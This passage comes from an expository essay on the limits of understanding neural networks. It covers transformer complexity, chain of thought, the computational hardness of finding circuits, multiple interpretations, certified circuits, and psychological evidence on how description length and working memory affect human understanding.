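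The result is less encouraging for a person trying to understand a network than it sounds, because it limits how many steps must happen one after another but not how much happens at each step. Looking up an entry in a table of random coin tosses takes almost no depth, yet the table has no short description. Someone working through a large language model with a pencil must still do every operation, even if many of them could happen at the same time. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, the theorem does rule out one forward pass containing an unlimited run of something like rule 110. If such a pass is hard to understand, the amount of computation in it is therefore a more likely reason than a long chain of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that threshold circuits would be a good language for describing the mechanisms that researchers extract from transformers.

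### Writing out the steps

Their bound no longer applies when a transformer takes its own output as input. Chatbots do this whenever they generate text, since each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that most modern language models write out intermediate reasoning, known as chain of thought, in this way. Each generated token adds another forward pass, so the number of consecutive steps is no longer fixed.

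How much this helps depends on how many steps the model writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that with about log n steps, where n is the input length, a transformer still can't solve P-complete problems, on the usual assumption that these need more than logarithmic memory. With about n steps, it can solve only problems that an ordinary computer could solve in roughly n² time. When the number of steps can be any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result.

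According to *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), if a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can decide a problem in r steps, some transformer can decide it by generating on the order of r tokens. A transformer can therefore compute Rule 110 if it generates enough tokens. Computing one cell after t steps takes t² cell updates, so for t = 1,000 a transformer would need to generate roughly a million tokens. This is possible in theory but would take a lot of computation.

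If a model wrote out rule 110 row by row, anyone could see what it was doing and check any line, but there might be no quicker way to find its answer than to wait for it. As with the chess program that plays out every game, the mechanism would be clear even though the result was hard to predict. It would be clear partly because the steps were written down. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) examines another way to get more consecutive steps, which is to send the activations through the same layers repeatedly without producing any text. This leaves no written steps to read.

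### Shortcuts to automata

Many step-by-step processes have shortcuts that fit into a few layers, and gradient descent can find them. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence from automata that are simpler than cellular automata. Each has a finite number of states and receives one symbol at a time, and its new state depends only on the old state and the symbol. The obvious way to find the state after T symbols is to take T steps. Liu and colleagues call a family of networks a shortcut if the number of layers grows more slowly than T. To exclude networks that store every possible answer, they focused on shortcuts whose width grows no faster than a fixed power of T.

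A shortcut of this kind always exists. The trick is to combine the moves before applying any of them. Suppose a counter stands on square 1, 2 or 3, and the symbols R and L move it one square right or left unless it is at the edge. Each symbol is then a small table that gives the new square for each old one, and two tables combine into a third:

```
moves             from 1   from 2   from 3
R                    2        3        3
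L                    1        1        2
R then R             3        3        3
L then R             2        2        3
R, R, L, R           3        3        3
```

The last row comes from combining the two rows above it. A layer can combine many neighbouring pairs at once, so each round halves the number of tables, and ten rounds are enough for 1,000 moves. The doubling trick for rule 90 works similarly.

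Some automata allow an even shallower network. The parity automaton tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. One transformer layer can do this, because attention can count all the 1s at once and the small network after it can determine whether the count is odd. An algebraic theorem by Krohn and Rhodes shows that a large class of automata can be built from counters of this kind and resettable memories. Liu and colleagues used this theorem to prove that transformers can simulate every automaton in the class with a number of layers that doesn't depend on T, though it does depend on the number of states, and the required width can be enormous. The class leaves out automata that can produce every rearrangement of five objects. A fixed number of layers is not enough for those automata unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Whether the two are equal is another open question.

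Training may not find a shortcut even if one exists. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. There are at least 2^100 possible sequences and the networks saw at most a million, so they could not succeed by memorising. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind, though training was unstable and many runs did much worse. A network with at most 16 layers can't carry out 100 steps one after another, so the successful networks must have found some kind of shortcut.

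In a few cases, Liu and colleagues could also see how the network did it. For a counter moving along a line of squares, they had designed a shortcut by hand that finds the last time the counter hit either edge. They found attention patterns in a trained network that locate those same moments. Ordinary gradient descent had produced an identifiable mechanism, which Wolfram did not find in his models. The success is modest because they knew what to look for and could interpret only a small number of simple networks.

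The shortcuts failed on unusual inputs. Accuracy on the parity task fell when Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s from the one half used in training. The network probably counts the 1s and has learned separately whether each count it has seen is odd or even. Only about one in a thousand random 100-symbol sequences has more than 65 1s, so the network had little chance to learn the large counts. It did poorly on rare counts, as this explanation predicts. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state one symbol at a time, made no mistakes on these tests. Neither did transformers that Liu and colleagues had trained to write out each state and rely mainly on recent states.

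These failures show why it is useful to know a network's mechanism. A person who knows only that the network "computes parity" will predict its output correctly on ordinary sequences but incorrectly on many unusual ones. Knowing that it counts first lets them also predict where it will go wrong, and either description fits in a sentence.

### The Complexity Gap theorem

Two recent papers argue on general grounds that explanations of complicated networks must fail. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats the network as a function f from inputs to outputs, and its explanation as another such function g. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. By the paper's Complexity Gap theorem, if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a certain constant, then f and g differ on at least one input.

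To prove this, suppose that f and g agree on every input. Then they are the same function, so the shortest program for g also computes f. K(f) is therefore no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem is correct, but it guarantees only a single error. Suppose a lock accepts one random 1,000-bit password and rejects all others. A complete description of the lock has to contain the password, so it takes roughly 1,000 bits. The explanation "it rejects every password" is far shorter and is wrong about only one of the 2^1000 possible inputs. Most people who try the lock could rely on that explanation, but it would be useless to someone who wants to know whether the lock can be opened. We can't use the theorem to determine whether the error in a short explanation of a given network matters for our purpose.

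The theorem also doesn't rule out long explanations, such as a perfect one several hundred pages long. K(f) may also be smaller than it seems, because a training program and its random seed may already describe the network completely, as with AlphaGo Zero. The theorem would then rule out only explanations shorter than the program and seed together.

Rao also tries to show that the errors must be large, but one of the results can't be right as stated. Rao claims that any explanation even slightly shorter than a random table of yes-or-no answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the entries. An explanation that contains the first 60% of the table and gives "no" for the rest is wrong on only about 20%. The proof does work for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table, but a random table is a poor model of a trained network. Its old entries can't be used to predict new ones, whereas networks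 are useful because they do well on inputs they weren't trained on.

Another result applies to functions whose output can't change too quickly. One way to describe such a function is to divide the space of inputs into small boxes and record a value for each. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Rao takes this as the reason models with many inputs are so hard to explain. But the growth comes from this particular method, and some functions that meet the same condition have much shorter descriptions. For example, a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs can be described completely by its 1,000 weights.

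Rao concludes from this analysis that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can follow and negligible error. The gap theorem doesn't support this conclusion by itself, since one error in 2^1000 inputs is negligible by most standards. Rao accepts that an explanation for a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than one for all inputs, and people usually want the limited kind.

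### The argument from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, draws a stronger conclusion from history. In the 1980s, engineers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. Cheng's argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a large language model.
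2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems have proved strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the second step.

Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly those that rules can't capture.

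This argument is flawed because "expert system" changes meaning between steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it covers every possible set of readable rules, including ones nobody has written. In step 4 it covers only the systems that engineers built from what specialists could tell them. The failure of those systems shows that interviews were a bad way to get the rules, but better rules may still exist, and researchers may be able to get them by studying a trained network.

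Even if the argument worked, it would show only that the rules fail to capture some of a model's behaviour, not that this behaviour is the valuable part. Some of what language models do better than expert systems might be explainable, and some of what nobody can explain might be useless quirks. The second step also requires a description to be correct on every input. An approximate explanation can be weaker than the model without contradiction.

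Cheng's second argument doesn't depend on history. Language and logic are discrete, whereas in a neural network (or a butcher's skilled hand) many continuous quantities influence one another at once, and Cheng thinks this mismatch makes a complete description impossible in principle. But Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line and describes planets that all pull on one another continuously. Working out the consequences of such a law often takes difficult computation, but the law itself is readable. In any case, the weights and activations of a network on a digital computer are discrete, since they are strings of bits.

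Despite the paper's title, Cheng accepts that partial, local explanations have scientific and safety value, and asks researchers only to give up hope of a complete explanation. This is reasonable, but neither the history of expert systems nor the gap theorem shows how good partial explanations can become.

### What the weights contain

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can specify the architecture, training objective and learning rule of a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network, however, has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that these weights have any short description, because they describe a world full of arbitrary facts. People know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. No simple principle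 generates such facts, so a network that learns them has to store them.

Lillicrap and Kording supported this by noting that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. This figure comes from studies published between 2015 and 2018, and they pointed to one from 2018 as a possible exception. It therefore reflects what the methods of that time could do, and shorter descriptions may exist.

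At 16 bits each, 100,000 numbers take up 200 kilobytes, about as much as the text of a short novel. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people store more than a megabyte of information about their own language, so size alone would not prevent a person from understanding such a network. But Lillicrap and Kording also stress that the compressed networks were no easier to understand than the originals, which suggests that format matters as well as size.

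Lillicrap and Kording left open that someone may find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks. They set a demanding test for such a language, which is that a programmer could use it to write a good image recogniser or Go player without training a network. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues more pessimistically that deep networks have a complexity that no human can reduce, whatever their language or skill. Lillicrap and Kording also gave a reason to doubt the comparison with gases that Wolfram relied on for his loophole. A few numbers such as temperature and pressure can summarise a gas because its atoms are interchangeable, but each cell in a brain may be unique, and its state may depend on everything the animal has learned. The same seems true of the units in a trained network, although some may be alike enough to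 group together.

Lillicrap and Kording treated Go as another task too rich to compress, but it seems to be hard for a different reason. An image network's facts about balloons come from its training data, and no amount of computation would recover them from the training code alone. AlphaGo Zero's weights, however, follow from its training program and random seed. They may look just as incompressible as an image network's weights, but only because it takes an enormous amount of computation to get from the program and seed to the weights.

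## If a short explanation exists, can it be found?

Finding a short description of a network from its weights can also take an enormous amount of computation. A network may need little computation to run and have a short, readable explanation, yet someone with all the weights could not find that explanation in a lifetime of computing. The comment doesn't mention this difficulty.

Suppose a network has 60 neurons (also called units), and a certain task depends on only a small group of them. Identifying that group would be a good start on an explanation. But 60 neurons have 2^60 subsets, or about 10^18. Testing them all at a billion a second would take 36 years, and each extra neuron would double the time.

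That number alone doesn't prove that the search is hard, because there may be a better method than trying every possibility. Sixty numbered cards can be arranged in about 10^82 orders, yet anyone can sort them in a few minutes. To show that a search is hard, we need an argument that covers every possible method.

### Circuit queries

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) made such arguments for many questions that researchers ask about the insides of networks. They define a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons together with the connections among them. Their basic query is to find, for a given network, input and size limit, a circuit within the limit that gives the same output as the whole network on that input when all the other neurons are removed. They call such a circuit sufficient. The query is local because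 it concerns only given inputs, whereas a global query is to find a circuit that agrees with the network on every possible input.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that the local query is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where, if the answer is yes, there is a solution that a computer can check in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. A proposed answer to the local query is easy to check by counting the neurons, running the circuit and comparing the outputs. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

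The proof encodes a known NP-complete problem as a network. One instance of the problem is to decide whether any four guests at a large party all know one another. The network has one neuron for each guest, and the input switches all of these on. It also has one neuron for each pair of guests who know each other, which fires only if both guests' neurons are on. The output neuron fires only if at least six pair neurons fire, because four people form six pairs. We assume at least six pairs of guests know each other, so the full network's output neuron fires.

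A sufficient circuit of at most 12 neurons must contain the input, the output and six pair neurons, which leaves room for only four guest neurons. Four guests can supply six pairs only if they all know one another, so the circuit exists exactly when such a group does. A computer can try every group of four, but the same construction works for groups of any size, and no fast method is known for the general problem. This network has a short explanation that anyone can check, and the only difficulty is finding it.

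### Shallow networks and approximate answers

The difficulty arises even in networks with few layers. The party network has four layers no matter how many guests there are. It also has a single input and a single output, and its connections all have weight 1 or 0.

Complexity theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved by a method where the part of the running time that grows very fast depends only on some quantity that stays small in practice. For example, a method that took 2^d × n² steps for a network with n neurons and d layers would be practical for shallow networks. Problems that are "W[1]-hard" have no such method, assuming a conjecture that is widely believed but unproved. Adolfi and colleagues showed that finding sufficient circuits is W[1]-hard even when the depth, the numbers of inputs and outputs, the largest weight and the size of the requested circuit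 are all small.

Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help much either. On similar assumptions, they ruled out fast methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, and fast methods that can come within any chosen percentage of its size, taking longer for smaller percentages. They also ruled out fast methods that are wrong in only a small number of cases, fast methods that are right with high probability, and methods that are always right but only usually fast. They left for future work the case where the circuit's output may differ slightly from the network's. This is a large gap, since people are often happy with an explanation that is only approximately right.

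Several related queries are hard in the same ways. One is to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output. Another, called patching, is to find a small set of neurons whose activations, when copied from a run on a second input, make the network answer as it would for that input. Even counting the sufficient circuits is hard, so there is no quick general way to tell whether they are common enough for a search to find one by chance.

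### Checking every input

A global query asks whether there is a circuit that agrees with the network on all inputs. Even checking a proposed circuit can be hard, because it requires ruling out a disagreement on any input, and a network with 60 yes-or-no inputs has about 10^18 possible combinations of them. Problems of the form "is there an x such that for all y" make up a class called Σ2, which contains NP and is probably larger. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the global query with a size limit is Σ2-complete, so it is among the hardest problems in that class.

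The difference affects whether existing software can help. A computer can quickly translate any NP-complete problem into the question of whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition in a list. Programs called solvers often work well on large lists of this kind, and they might find local circuits too. No such quick translation exists for global queries unless the two classes are equal.

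Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which an explanation matches a network on the tested inputs but fails on others. But such failures can happen even when no difficult search is involved. For example, the distance rule for the two-unit network fails on large numbers, and the weights make it easy to see why. The theorem shows that there is no fast general method for finding a small circuit that is guaranteed to be free of such failures.

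### Quasi-minimal circuits

Some queries are easy because a computer can judge each neuron separately, while hard queries involve combinations of neurons. For example, a computer can quickly list the neurons that respond strongly to every picture in one set and weakly to every picture in another.

A toy network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows what goes wrong with combinations. It has two yes-or-no inputs, a and b, and six parts:

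```
part 1 = b            part 4 = a XOR b
part 2 = a            part 5 = a XOR b
part 3 = a            part 6 = b XOR b = 0
output = XOR of all six parts = b
```

Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other out, and so do parts 4 and 5. Part 1 alone is therefore a sufficient circuit, and there is no smaller one.

Suppose someone looks for the short explanation by removing one part at a time, starting from the end, and keeping each change that leaves the output correct. They can remove part 6, but then removing any one of the remaining five parts changes the output. The resulting circuit reproduces the network but is five times larger than necessary.

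Adolfi and colleagues defined a more modest goal that fast methods can reach, the quasi-minimal circuit. This is a sufficient circuit with at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it, though other neurons in it may be useless. In the toy network, all six parts qualify as a quasi-minimal circuit because removing part 1 changes the output.

One way to find a quasi-minimal circuit is to list the neurons in any order and remove them from the front. The circuit works with no neurons removed and fails with all of them removed, so there must be a breaking point where removing one more neuron makes the circuit fail. The search begins by testing the circuit with the first half of the list removed. If the circuit still works, there is a breaking point in the second half, and if it fails, there is one in the first. Repeatedly halving the range in this way finds a breaking point in about six tests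 for 60 neurons and about 20 for a million.

In 2023 Conmy and colleagues published a widely used algorithm that goes through a network's components one by one and removes those that barely affect its behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that because the algorithm is fast, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why it often returns something useful, and why its circuits reportedly contain superfluous parts, vary with the settings and fail on new inputs. Adolfi and colleagues did not test this explanation experimentally, and a badly chosen set of examples could cause some of the same problems.

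### How far the proofs reach

All of these are worst-case results, which show that no fast method works for every network. The proofs use networks built by hand, and training may never produce anything like them. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far is against it, because existing search methods disagree with one another and often find circuits that are not faithful. These failures are suggestive, but they could also mean that the methods are poor.

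The proofs also concern multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks like the two-unit example. Transformers contain such networks, so the results also apply to searches for individual neurons inside a transformer. They don't directly cover searches over other units, such as whole blocks of neurons. Larger blocks leave fewer combinations to try, but even 60 blocks have about 10^18 subsets.

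A more basic limit of the theorems is that a small circuit and a short explanation are different things. The two-unit network needs both of its hidden units to give the right distance for every pair of numbers, so its smallest global circuit is the whole network, but the word "distance" is enough to explain it. Conversely, a person can know which 12 neurons are in a circuit without knowing what they compute. The theorems are about searching for small circuits, which is one common way of looking for explanations, and a person who guesses what a network computes may be able to skip that search.

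The difficulty of finding an explanation belongs on the list separately from reducibility. A defender of the comment could say they are the same, since getting from weights to an explanation is itself a computation and may have no shortcut. But the comment is about the dynamics of the network, and the party network finishes in four layers. The result does support the comment in another respect, because the search is as hard for a computer as for a person and doesn't depend on what people find intuitive. Only one person has to do the search, since everyone else can then use the circuit that person finds.

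### More than one explanation

A search may also produce too many answers. In the toy network, parts 2 and 4 together make another sufficient circuit, since a XOR (a XOR b) is b. Someone could say with equal truth that the answer comes from part 1 or from parts 2 and 4, with the rest canceling out in either case.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, tested every circuit in it, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates (such as AND and OR) that were consistent with the activations. This gave 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

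One neuron can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a neuron has two binary inputs, and its activation is the number of inputs that are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on".

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One candidate algorithm computes XOR as "a or b, but not both" and the other as "a without b, or b without a". To test for a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 placements.

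When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on single logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. These are underestimates, because they had to leave out the denser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but not to one. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

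These counts probably overstate the problem. Two explanations count as incompatible here even if they locate the same algorithm in slightly different parts of the network, so many of the 45,543 may be minor variants. The AND and OR readings also conflict only because each reduces three activation levels to two, and describing the neuron as counting its inputs avoids the conflict. XOR also has only four input combinations (Méloux and colleagues added a little random noise to them), which leaves few chances to tell explanations apart.

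Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what people want to do. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different things but make the same predictions. Either would satisfy the working definition of understanding. But circuits with the same outputs can still mislead someone who wants to change the network. A person who thinks that part 1 alone produces the toy network's output would expect removing part 2 to change nothing, but the output would become a XOR b. The two research groups in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example may have run into this kind of ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, in which an explanation must also account for the parts it leaves out. In the toy network, such a test would reject both short circuits and require an explanation to mention the cancelling parts.

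### Circuits with guarantees

Two papers from 2026 replace some of the testing with proof. Hadad and colleagues wanted circuits that agree with the network on every input in a region, such as all pictures that differ from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel. This requirement lies between a local query and a global one, because the region contains far more pictures than anyone could test, but all are close to known examples.

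Their method places the full network and the circuit side by side and feeds both the same input. A verifier, which is a program that proves limits on what a network can output, then tries to show that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in the region. The search removes one part at a time and keeps a removal only if the verifier succeeds. Hadad and colleagues compared this with the usual approach, which runs the same search but checks only the sample pictures. The parts were single neurons in the digit network and filters in the others. (A filter is a pattern detector that the network applies all over an image.)

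| Task | Parts in network | Usual circuit: size | Usual circuits that hold across the region | Certified circuit: size | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

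All of the certified circuits hold across the region, because the search rejects any that don't. Most of the usual circuits fail on pictures very close to the ones used to find them, and fixing this takes only a few more parts. But the certified search takes longer than the usual one, which finishes in less than a second. Verification is NP-hard, and these networks are tiny by current standards.

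For the digit network, Hadad and colleagues also computed a lower limit on the size of any circuit that passes. In some runs their one-at-a-time search reached this limit, so it found the smallest circuit despite the worst-case theorems. The limit is valid only if adding parts to a sufficient circuit always leaves it sufficient. The toy network does not meet this requirement, because part 1 is sufficient but parts 1 and 2 together are not. Hadad and colleagues proved that the requirement is met, under a technical condition, when the circuit must also tolerate a wide enough range of activations in the parts outside it.

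Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a different guarantee in *Certified Circuits*: the circuit won't change if someone slightly edits the set of examples used to find it. They delete examples at random, run an ordinary circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep only the parts that appear in nearly every run for the final circuit. With their standard settings for images, they can be 99.9% confident that adding, removing or replacing any one example would not affect these parts.

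This works on much larger networks than verification does. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the certified circuits did three simple tasks as accurately as the usual circuits, with 38% to 75% fewer connections. In ResNet-101, an image network, certified circuits for particular kinds of object were about half the size of the usual circuits and recognised those objects in 95% of pictures, compared with 83%.

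However, the full image network recognised the same objects only 78% of the time. A circuit that is right much more often than its network can't be a faithful account of what the network does. Anani and colleagues also measured each circuit's accuracy only on pictures of its own object, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100%. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so they gave different answers for most of the photographs. The guarantee means that another researcher with nearly the same examples would get the same circuit, but not that the circuit explains the network's answers.

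## Does complexity predict what people find hard?

Suppose the search succeeds and a person has a correct description of a system. If complexity makes systems hard to understand, a long description should be harder to learn and use than a short one. Psychologists have tested this on categories simple enough that a reader can check the length of each description by hand.

### Six ways to divide eight objects

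Three features with two values each, such as large or small, black or white, and round or square, give eight different objects. An experimenter picks four of them as the members of a category, and a learner has to find out which four. There are 70 ways to choose, but many are the same rule applied to different features. In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins sorted them into six types and measured how hard people found each one. Type I was the easiest, followed by type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and type VI was the hardest.

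Nobody had a simple explanation for this order until *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) proposed that a category's difficulty depends on the length of its shortest formula. The formulas combine features with AND, OR and NOT, and their length is the number of features in them, counting repeats. "(Large AND black) OR (large AND white)" has length 4, but it is equivalent to "large", so the category's shortest formula has length 1. Feldman calculated lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 for the six types, which matches their order of difficulty.

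He then ran a much larger test, with 41 types of category that used three or four features and picked out two to four objects. The objects were pictures of amoebas whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. For each new species, the 215 participants had 10 to 20 seconds to study a screen that showed every member and every non-member. They then saw the same amoebas one at a time and said whether each belonged to the species.

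Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer. Length and one other factor together explained about half of the variation between categories, which is impressive for a measure based on logic rather than psychology. Feldman concluded that a concept's difficulty reflects its mathematical complexity, not a uniquely human bias.

The other factor does not fit well with that conclusion. Feldman tested most categories in two versions, one in which the smaller group of amoebas was the species and one in which the larger group was. Both versions have the same length, because his measure doesn't count NOT, and both divide the amoebas into the same two groups. But people did better when the smaller group was the species. He thought this also explains why people learn "large and black" more easily than "large or black". Each has length 2, but the first covers one of the four combinations of size and colour,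 and the second covers three.

The experiment can't separate description length from the amount of computation either, since a longer formula usually takes more operations to apply. About half of the variation also remains unexplained, especially for categories with four features. *The logic of human learning* (Chater, 2000), a commentary published with the experiment, called the result important but asked how far it applies beyond yes-or-no features. *Categorization Under Complexity* (Fass and Feldman, 2002) went beyond such features by testing a wide range of two-dimensional categories, from simple to highly irregular, and found that description length again gave a good account of how well people learned them.

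### Which symbols are basic?

Finding the shortest formula is a hard computation in general, and Feldman relied on rules of thumb such as factoring. In 2006 the psychologist Ronaldo Vigo pointed out that some of the resulting formulas were not the shortest. This is easy to check for type III. Call the three features a, b and c:

```
Feldman's formula:   (NOT a AND NOT (b AND c)) OR (a AND NOT b AND c)     length 6
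a shorter one:       (NOT a AND NOT c) OR (NOT b AND c)                   length 4
```

Both formulas pick out the same four objects. Type IV also shortens, from 6 to 5. After these corrections, types II and III have the same length, but people still find type II easier, so length no longer predicts the order exactly.

Someone who wants to save the prediction could say that these formulas use the wrong symbols. "Exactly one of a and b" is (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b), which has length 4. If XOR is a basic symbol, the same condition is just a XOR b, with length 2. Type II is the opposite condition, that a and b match, so its length also drops from 4 to 2 while type III stays at 4. That restores the right order for those two types, but XOR shortens some of the others as well:

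| Type | An object belongs if | Difficulty for people | Feldman's length | Shortest with AND, OR, NOT | Shortest with XOR added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | a is absent | easiest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | a and b are both present or both absent | second easiest | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | b is absent if c is present, and a is absent if c is absent | middle | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | at most one of a, b and c is present | middle | 6 | 5 | 5 |
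| V | a is present exactly when b and c both are | middle | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | an even number of a, b and c are present | hardest | 10 | 10 | 3 |

With XOR as a basic symbol, type VI should be easier than types III and IV, yet people find it the hardest. So neither set of symbols gives the order that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins observed. Perhaps people readily notice whether two features match but have trouble extending the comparison to a third. If so, this is a fact about people that nobody could work out from the eight objects alone.

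Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman studied this question systematically in 2016 by comparing how well many sets of basic symbols predicted the course of people's learning. The data were enough to distinguish between the sets. The choice of features matters in the same way. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) describe this line of research as measuring a concept's complexity when expressed in simple perceptual features. If the amoebas had a visible spot whenever their size and shading matched, a type II category based on size and shading would have length 1.

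### The invariance theorem

The fixed limit on how far two general-purpose languages can disagree about description length comes from the invariance theorem. Let K_A(x) be the number of bits in the shortest program in language A that outputs x, and let K_B(x) be the same for language B. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant c such that

```
K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c    for every x
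```

The proof uses an interpreter, written in A, that can run any program written in B. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program that outputs x. The constant c is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. Swapping A and B gives a similar limit in the other direction.

The theorem doesn't cover the formulas above, because they are not a general-purpose language. To express the XOR of two expressions with only AND, OR and NOT, we have to write each expression twice. The XOR of two, four and eight features therefore has length 4, 16 and 64, compared with 2, 4 and 8 when XOR is a basic symbol, and the gap grows without limit. In a general-purpose language, we can define XOR once and then use its name, so the definition adds only a constant to the length.

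The constant is unimportant for very long descriptions, but it matters for the short explanations people want, such as "this network computes distance". Suppose that learning a new mathematical language means absorbing a textbook of a million characters, or about 8 million bits. That is roughly seven millionths of the 1.12 trillion bits in the weights of a 70-billion-weight model, but far longer than any such explanation. When descriptions differ by only a few symbols, as in the six types, a change of language can even reverse their order.

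This is probably the strongest reason to think the comment leaves out something specific to people. The language that matters is the one a person already thinks in. Studying can change that language, which answers the objection as far as vocabulary goes. But the theorem is only about length. It assumes the interpreter has as much time and memory as it needs, and people have very little working memory.

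### How many variables at once?

*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) measured how many variables people can relate to one another at once. The participants were 30 academics and graduate students who had experience with the kind of data in the experiment. Each problem showed a bar graph of made-up data and an incomplete description, which the participant had to complete to match the graph.

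The simplest descriptions involved two variables. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. A third variable, such as icing, could change the size of that difference, and a fourth could change the effect of the icing. Participants had to consider all the variables together to answer. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news release about the study, explains that Halford and colleagues wanted this because people usually cope with a complicated problem by breaking it into familiar chunks, as when a baker treats "cream butter, sugar and egg together" as one step.

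To control for the amount of information, the experiment also compared one four-variable problem with two three-variable problems. Both tasks had 16 bars and about the same amount of text, but participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables. With five, they did no better than chance. One participant said, "I kept losing information."

Halford and colleagues concluded that people can handle at most about four variables at once. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford also said that people could not understand a five-dimensional world. This doesn't follow from the experiment, which tested how many variables people can relate at once. Mathematicians routinely prove things about five-dimensional spaces by working with a few coordinates at a time.

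Other research on working memory has found similar limits. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the limit for young adults at three to five meaningful items. But the number depends on what one counts. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, the psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone argued for a limit closer to seven, because a person also has to keep the steps of a procedure active. Nelson Cowan, who had proposed four, replied that the tasks behind the higher figure gave participants time to rehearse and group items.

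The limit may apply mainly to the links between items. In the experiments reported in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019), people made more mistakes on longer lists of words. They mostly confused the right word with another from the same list and very rarely chose a word that wasn't on the list. They remembered the words but lost track of which belonged where. That would explain why relating five variables is so hard, since a relation consists entirely of links.

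Description length doesn't capture this kind of difficulty. To find out whether an even number of features are present out of 20, a person can check them one by one and remember only whether the count so far is odd or even. An arbitrary yes-or-no rule for five features takes 32 bits to write down as a table, but it may not break into smaller steps, in which case someone without the table would have to relate all five features at once. For a person, a long computation made of narrow steps can be easier than a short one that requires considering all the features together. A computer running the same two rules wouldn't have this difficulty with five features.

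### Working through small models

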